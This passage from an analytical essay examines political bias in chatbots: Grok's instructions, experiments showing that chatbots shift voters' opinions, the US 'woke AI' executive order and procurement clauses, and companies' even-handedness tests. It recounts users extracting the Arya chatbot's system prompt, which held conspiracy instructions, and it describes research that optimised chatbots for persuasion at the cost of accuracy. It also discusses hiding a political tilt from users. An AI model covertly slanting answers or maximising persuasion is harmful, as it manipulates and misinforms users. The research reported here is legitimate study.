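Collier told Kokotajlo that Grok's makers had tried to build an AI that isn't "a normie lib" (a conventional moderate liberal), but had only "somewhat limited success" because this is difficult. She thinks developers everywhere favour similar kinds of text as high-quality training data, so their models give similar answers to political questions. Musk's complaint about the mountain of left-wing text is a cruder version of the same theory.

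The *Times* results support her up to a point. xAI told Grok to be politically incorrect, and a third of its answers moved left anyway. But a system prompt is a weak tool, and it was the only one the reporters varied. By 2026 Grok had become an outlier in tests such as Khetan and Khetan's, which reached it through a service for developers, presumably without the political instructions used on X. If so, some of the slant now comes from the model itself rather than the prompt. The tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but the experiment that retrained Llama on Chinese state media shows that further training can reverse a model's answer to a political question. Training text seems to set a model's initial leaning, and a determined developer can change it, at least on chosen subjects.

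Kokotajlo's reply was that Collier was looking in the wrong place. Training Grok to talk about white genocide "backfires horribly", he said, and a competent operator would use a tilt too slight for outsiders to notice. (By xAI's account nobody trained Grok to do this, since one edit to the prompt was enough.)

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether a slant backfires once users know about it. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of them first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side, reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. Warned participants also argued back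 more. An operator who wants to persuade people therefore has a reason to hide a slant, though "horribly" overstates the damage from being found out, at least on economic questions like these.

Collier's main evidence is that chatbots give similar answers, but they would also do so if there were a hidden tilt. To test Collier's view, a developer could fine-tune copies of one model towards the left and the right with equal effort, then see whether the right-wing copy drifts back on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't cover. To test for a hidden tilt, researchers could randomly assign people to different chatbots for several months and survey their opinions before and after. xAI's records of what it rewards in training would be even more direct evidence.

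Researchers can also look for bias in places where it would benefit the owner. Koch and Posztos checked whether Grokipedia treated Republicans differently in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, and found no extra bias. This is evidence against one specific form of manipulation, but Grokipedia could still favor Musk's views in general.

### Smaller services and their users

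Some chatbots are closer to the weak right-wing services in the forecast. Gab, a small social network with a far-right following, launched one called Arya in 2024. Users soon got it to print its system prompt, which included instructions to be impartial and also to believe that the 2020 election was rigged, that climate change is a scam and that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated.

Truth Social, Trump's social network, added an AI search tool in August 2025. The tool runs on technology from Perplexity, a mainstream AI search company. Its early answers relied heavily on conservative outlets such as Fox News, but it still contradicted Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Truth Social rented its technology, like the small businesses in Kokotajlo's story, but its different selection of sources only partly changed the tool's politics.

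Grok doesn't fit Kokotajlo's forecast that right-wing chatbots would use backward technology. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Grok 3 took about twice as much computation as training GPT-4.5. Kokotajlo expected an outsider group to build on a small budget, and he didn't allow for one of the richest people in the world deciding to compete.

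Evidence that Americans choose chatbots by party is much weaker. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans who had read no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but most people in that group had no strong opinion about its politics. The warnings made members of both parties more suspicious and less willing to use AI again to challenge their views. On the left, some organisers have started a "QuitGPT" movement over political donations by AI companies and their executives. This could be the start of a partisan split, but it concerns opinions of chatbots, and someone who distrusts ChatGPT's politics may still use it for work every day.

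### Changing users' minds

The strongest evidence that chatbots can change political opinions comes from two papers published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In both, researchers told a chatbot to persuade people and measured their views before and after.

For the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. They collected 76,977 responses from paid adult participants in the UK, who talked with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. The chatbots shifted opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

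The team also tried training for persuasion, and one method comes close to Kokotajlo's 2021 idea of rewarding a chatbot for changing minds. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial models. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Fine-tuning on 9,000 successful conversations, without the second model, made no significant difference.

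Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence added about as much, 2.3 points more than telling it to "be as persuasive as you can". Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which gives little support to the old fear that AI would persuade people by knowing them intimately. Despite its size, Grok 3 was less persuasive than the newest GPT-4o, at 9 points compared with nearly 12.

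Making the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When told to rely on information, the newest GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift opinion by 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a Llama model told to make things up became less accurate and no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

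The *Nature* experiment dealt with elections, where opinions are harder to move. Two months before the 2024 election, David Rand of Cornell University and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections.

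In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Rand told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in those countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). About a third of the American effect lasted a month. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, even though the researchers had told both to stick to facts.

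A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

Participants in the *Nature* experiment knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results might underestimate what a hidden effort could do. Other features of the experiments probably inflate the results. Outside a study, people can close the chat window, and they also hear from the other side, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot.

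Nobody has shown that xAI, OpenAI or any other maker of a popular chatbot rewards the chatbot for changing users' political opinions. The instructions xAI has disclosed concern the content of Grok's answers and which sources it relies on. But according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. They wouldn't need a leading company's help, since the small Llama model in the *Science* experiments is free to download.

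## Neutrality as a political demand: the American fight over "woke AI"

Musk tried to correct what he saw as left-wing bias by changing his own chatbot. Other American conservatives want other companies' chatbots changed too. Since July 2025, the US government has had a policy of buying only politically neutral AI models. "Woke" originally meant alert to racial injustice, but conservatives now use it mostly as an insult for progressive views on race and gender. Whether the complaint that chatbots are woke is fair depends on how far mainstream chatbots lean left and on what a neutral chatbot would do.

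### Do mainstream chatbots lean left?

In most tests they do. The *Washington Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind popular chatbots. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Its answers supported abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers.

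Chatbots sold to conservatives leaned left as well. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers leaned left than right. Arya, the chatbot from Gab, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The *Post* supplied its own short system prompt, so its test may have missed political instructions that xAI and Gab use in their apps. If so, the result supports the theory that training text gives most models a similar initial leaning.

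OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context. The word limit probably made some answers more one-sided, but Gemini fit both sides into 30 words. The *Post* asked every question five times and found that the proportions stayed fairly stable.

It's harder to say how large the lean is, because that requires deciding what a neutral answer looks like. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and many conservatives wouldn't think the others biased for leaving it out. Khetan and Khetan's *PoliticsBench* had a similar problem, because even a deliberately balanced answer scored left of zero. Grok's rivals scored further left than that, so the choice of zero point explains only part of their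 lean. The models don't simply repeat majority opinion either, since those from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

### Three meanings of neutrality

People who call for a neutral chatbot may want any of three things:

- **Even-handedness:** the chatbot treats matched requests from opposed political sides equally well.
- **Not taking sides:** on a contested question, it sets out the main positions without favouring one, or declines to answer.
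- **Accuracy:** it gives the answer that the evidence supports, even if this helps one party.

Suppose one user asks for a speech arguing that tax cuts pay for themselves, and another asks for one arguing the opposite. Economists generally find that tax cuts recover only part of the lost revenue. An even-handed chatbot writes two equally forceful speeches, one of which misleads its audience. A chatbot that puts accuracy first adds a correction to the first speech, so it treats the two users unequally. A chatbot that tries not to take sides might refuse both requests, or it might add the opposing case to both speeches, which wrongly suggests that economists are evenly divided.

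The conflict is milder when a question depends mainly on values, as with the death penalty, because evidence can't settle it. Many scholars argue that neutrality is impossible even then, since a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger.

### The executive order of July 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he said that day that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The order itself, which appears in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more limited than that remark suggests. It directs the heads of federal agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built according to two principles:

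- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately encode political judgments in a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

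The only ideology the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating the racial or sexual mix in a model's output, discrimination, and the use of "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in the images it made. Google's Gemini had become notorious for such pictures in 2024.

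The order binds agencies and applies to companies only through their government contracts. A company that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time must pay the cost of removing its model. These rules don't cover the chatbots that companies offer to the public, since the order states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" private models.

The order leaves some freedom even to companies that sell to the government. Its ban on encoding ideological judgments covers only what developers do intentionally, so it may not apply to a slant that a model picks up from its pre-training data. A company can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The order therefore targets hidden ideological tuning more than the unintended lean that may explain much of what the *Post* measured.

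There is a good argument for such a rule. Civil servants may use a chatbot to summarise public comments on a regulation or to draft letters to benefit claimants. If its output subtly favours one party's outlook, the state is spending everyone's taxes on that party's behalf, and the people affected can't tell. Governments routinely set standards for what they buy, and a company that dislikes those standards can sell to someone else. A Democratic administration could use the same argument against buying a version of Grok instructed to be politically incorrect.

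The main argument against the order is that its definition of neutrality is partisan. The order names several progressive ideas as ideology and no conservative ones. Some of these ideas are also subjects of research. If an analyst asks a chatbot why employers call back fewer applicants with names common among Black Americans, an accurate answer may have to discuss unconscious bias, and its developer can't be sure whether the government will count this as truth-seeking or as dogma. In a critique of the order, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what a ban on such dogmas means in practice. This uncertainty lets officials punish answers they dislike and gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. This is a strong objection to the order's list of concepts, but it doesn't refute the case against buying tools with a hidden political slant.

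### From the order to contract terms

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 120 days to turn it into guidance. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance three weeks late, in a memo dated 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the order's two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

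Vought's requirements are mostly paperwork. An agency must ask for the company's acceptable-use rules, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. It may also ask for system prompts, the results of political-bias tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations, presumably including those made to uphold China's core socialist values. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

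Unlike the Chinese standard, the memo sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo on the legal site Lawfare for letting companies evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, went further. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause that would have applied wherever a company supplied AI to the government or used it to carry out a contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The GSA revised the draft in June, but trade groups still objected. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said the rules were hard to implement because language models produce probable answers and can't be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見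 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). CGP (2026), an association of contractors, pointed out that most contractors build on or use another company's model and generally can't guarantee its neutrality.

GSA gave way on much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, applies only when the government is buying AI and no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective. If the government ends a contract because the company broke its terms, the company's liability for removing the model is capped at 25% of the affected order's value. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

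Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and said they showed how unworkable the original requirement was. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), however, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that officials might use the phrase to exclude companies whose content they disliked.

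The Pentagon followed on 20 October with template contract language and a reminder that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Neither Will nor Harper mentions a company losing a contract over its model's political answers. The new terms had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December, so it's too soon to conclude that the government won't enforce them.

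### Threats and punishment outside the rules

Officials have also pressured AI companies without using these rules. In July 2025, shortly before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, although Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to produce a ranking. Bailey suggested that the answers might break the state's law against deceptive business practices and demanded internal records.

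A question like this has no purely factual answer, because any ranking depends on how much weight to give speeches, policies and alliances. Bailey nevertheless treated an unflattering opinion as a false statement to consumers. Companies that expect more such letters have a reason to make their chatbots refuse these questions, though Microsoft's experience suggests that refusing doesn't always help.

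The harshest action so far was against Anthropic. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a national security threat, 商傳媒 reported.

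The quarrel was about what the military could do with Claude, so the punishment wasn't enforcement of the "woke AI" order, which is about the political content of a model's answers. The punishment didn't match political slant either. OpenAI's model leaned further left than Claude in the *Post*'s test a few months later, and Trump didn't order agencies to drop OpenAI. "Woke" had become a label for a company that defied the administration, regardless of what its chatbot said about taxes or abortion.

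### How the companies test themselves

Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It gives a model matched requests, for instance to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and to argue that it weakens it, as eWeek's *Anthropic* describes. A second AI model then judges whether the two responses are equally detailed and engaged. A model fails a pair if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Fortune (2025) reported these scores:

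| Model | Developer | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic also tries to keep Claude politically neutral. In the system prompt, it tells Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to use neutral terms, and to describe each side's views well enough that supporters would recognise them as their own. It has trained Claude to avoid swaying users on high-stakes political questions, whereas Kokotajlo imagined chatbots being rewarded for changing users' minds.

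Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the judge, which is an obvious weakness. It also had GPT-5 judge 250 prompts as a check. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite but didn't do what the user asked. Llama's poor score therefore depends partly on the choice of judge.

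In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its newest models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no statement of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or which model had judged them. The site ran its own test on two of the Claude models, which each passed at least 34 of 36 pairs. That result is consistent with a high score, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm 99%.

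High scores on these tests are compatible with the *Post*'s findings. Anthropic measures whether a chatbot will argue either side when a user asks it to, while the *Post* measured which side it takes when nobody specifies one. A chatbot can write excellent speeches for and against the death penalty and still oppose it when asked for an answer. Neither test measures accuracy, the first of the two principles in Trump's order.

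### Did pressure from both sides produce evasion?

In his tenth footnote, Kokotajlo expected that where two opposed groups are both powerful, the loop of complaints and retraining would end with chatbots giving evasive answers. The United States in 2025 and 2026 was close to a test of this, since progressives had influence inside many technology companies and conservatives controlled the federal government.

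The outcome varied by company. Gemini's answers in the *Post*'s test fit the footnote best, though they set out both cases, which isn't quite "evasive". Claude set out both cases a little more than half the time. OpenAI's model mostly took the left's side, despite the pressure from the right. Brookings also tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. Conservative complaints have clearly changed how companies talk about neutrality and test for it, but there is weaker evidence that they have changed the chatbots' answers.

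Customer preference, as well as political pressure, could explain a both-sides answer. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed chatbots' answers to 10,000 Americans, who preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's position. A company that simply wanted satisfied customers might therefore design a chatbot like Gemini. Researchers would need dated copies of each model from before and after a scandal, or the companies' records of why they retrained it, to separate the two explanations.

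Kokotajlo predicted that the leading chatbots would lean left, and the measurements mostly bear him out, although a preference for single-payer health care is far more moderate than a call for automated luxury. In his story, conservatives leave for services of their own. He didn't predict that the federal government would join the complainants, as it did after conservatives won the White House and used its purchasing power against the mainstream companies. The resulting rules resemble the patchwork he described, because they cover the chatbot a civil servant uses at work but not the one they use at home.

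So far chatbots look more like a subject of America's political conflict than a cause of it. Sean Westwood, who runs the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth, told Schaul that both Democrats and Republicans doubt that AI is neutral and keep it "at arm's length from their votes". His lab's survey in March 2026 found that few Americans use AI to understand politics directly, though nearly half occasionally use it for news.

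Anthropic's figures for its own users are similar. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in a week before the November elections, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics or social issues, and only about 0.01% were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. On Election Day the political share rose to about 10%. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, according to *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026). But users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so slanted answers could have more influence there than in a presidential race.
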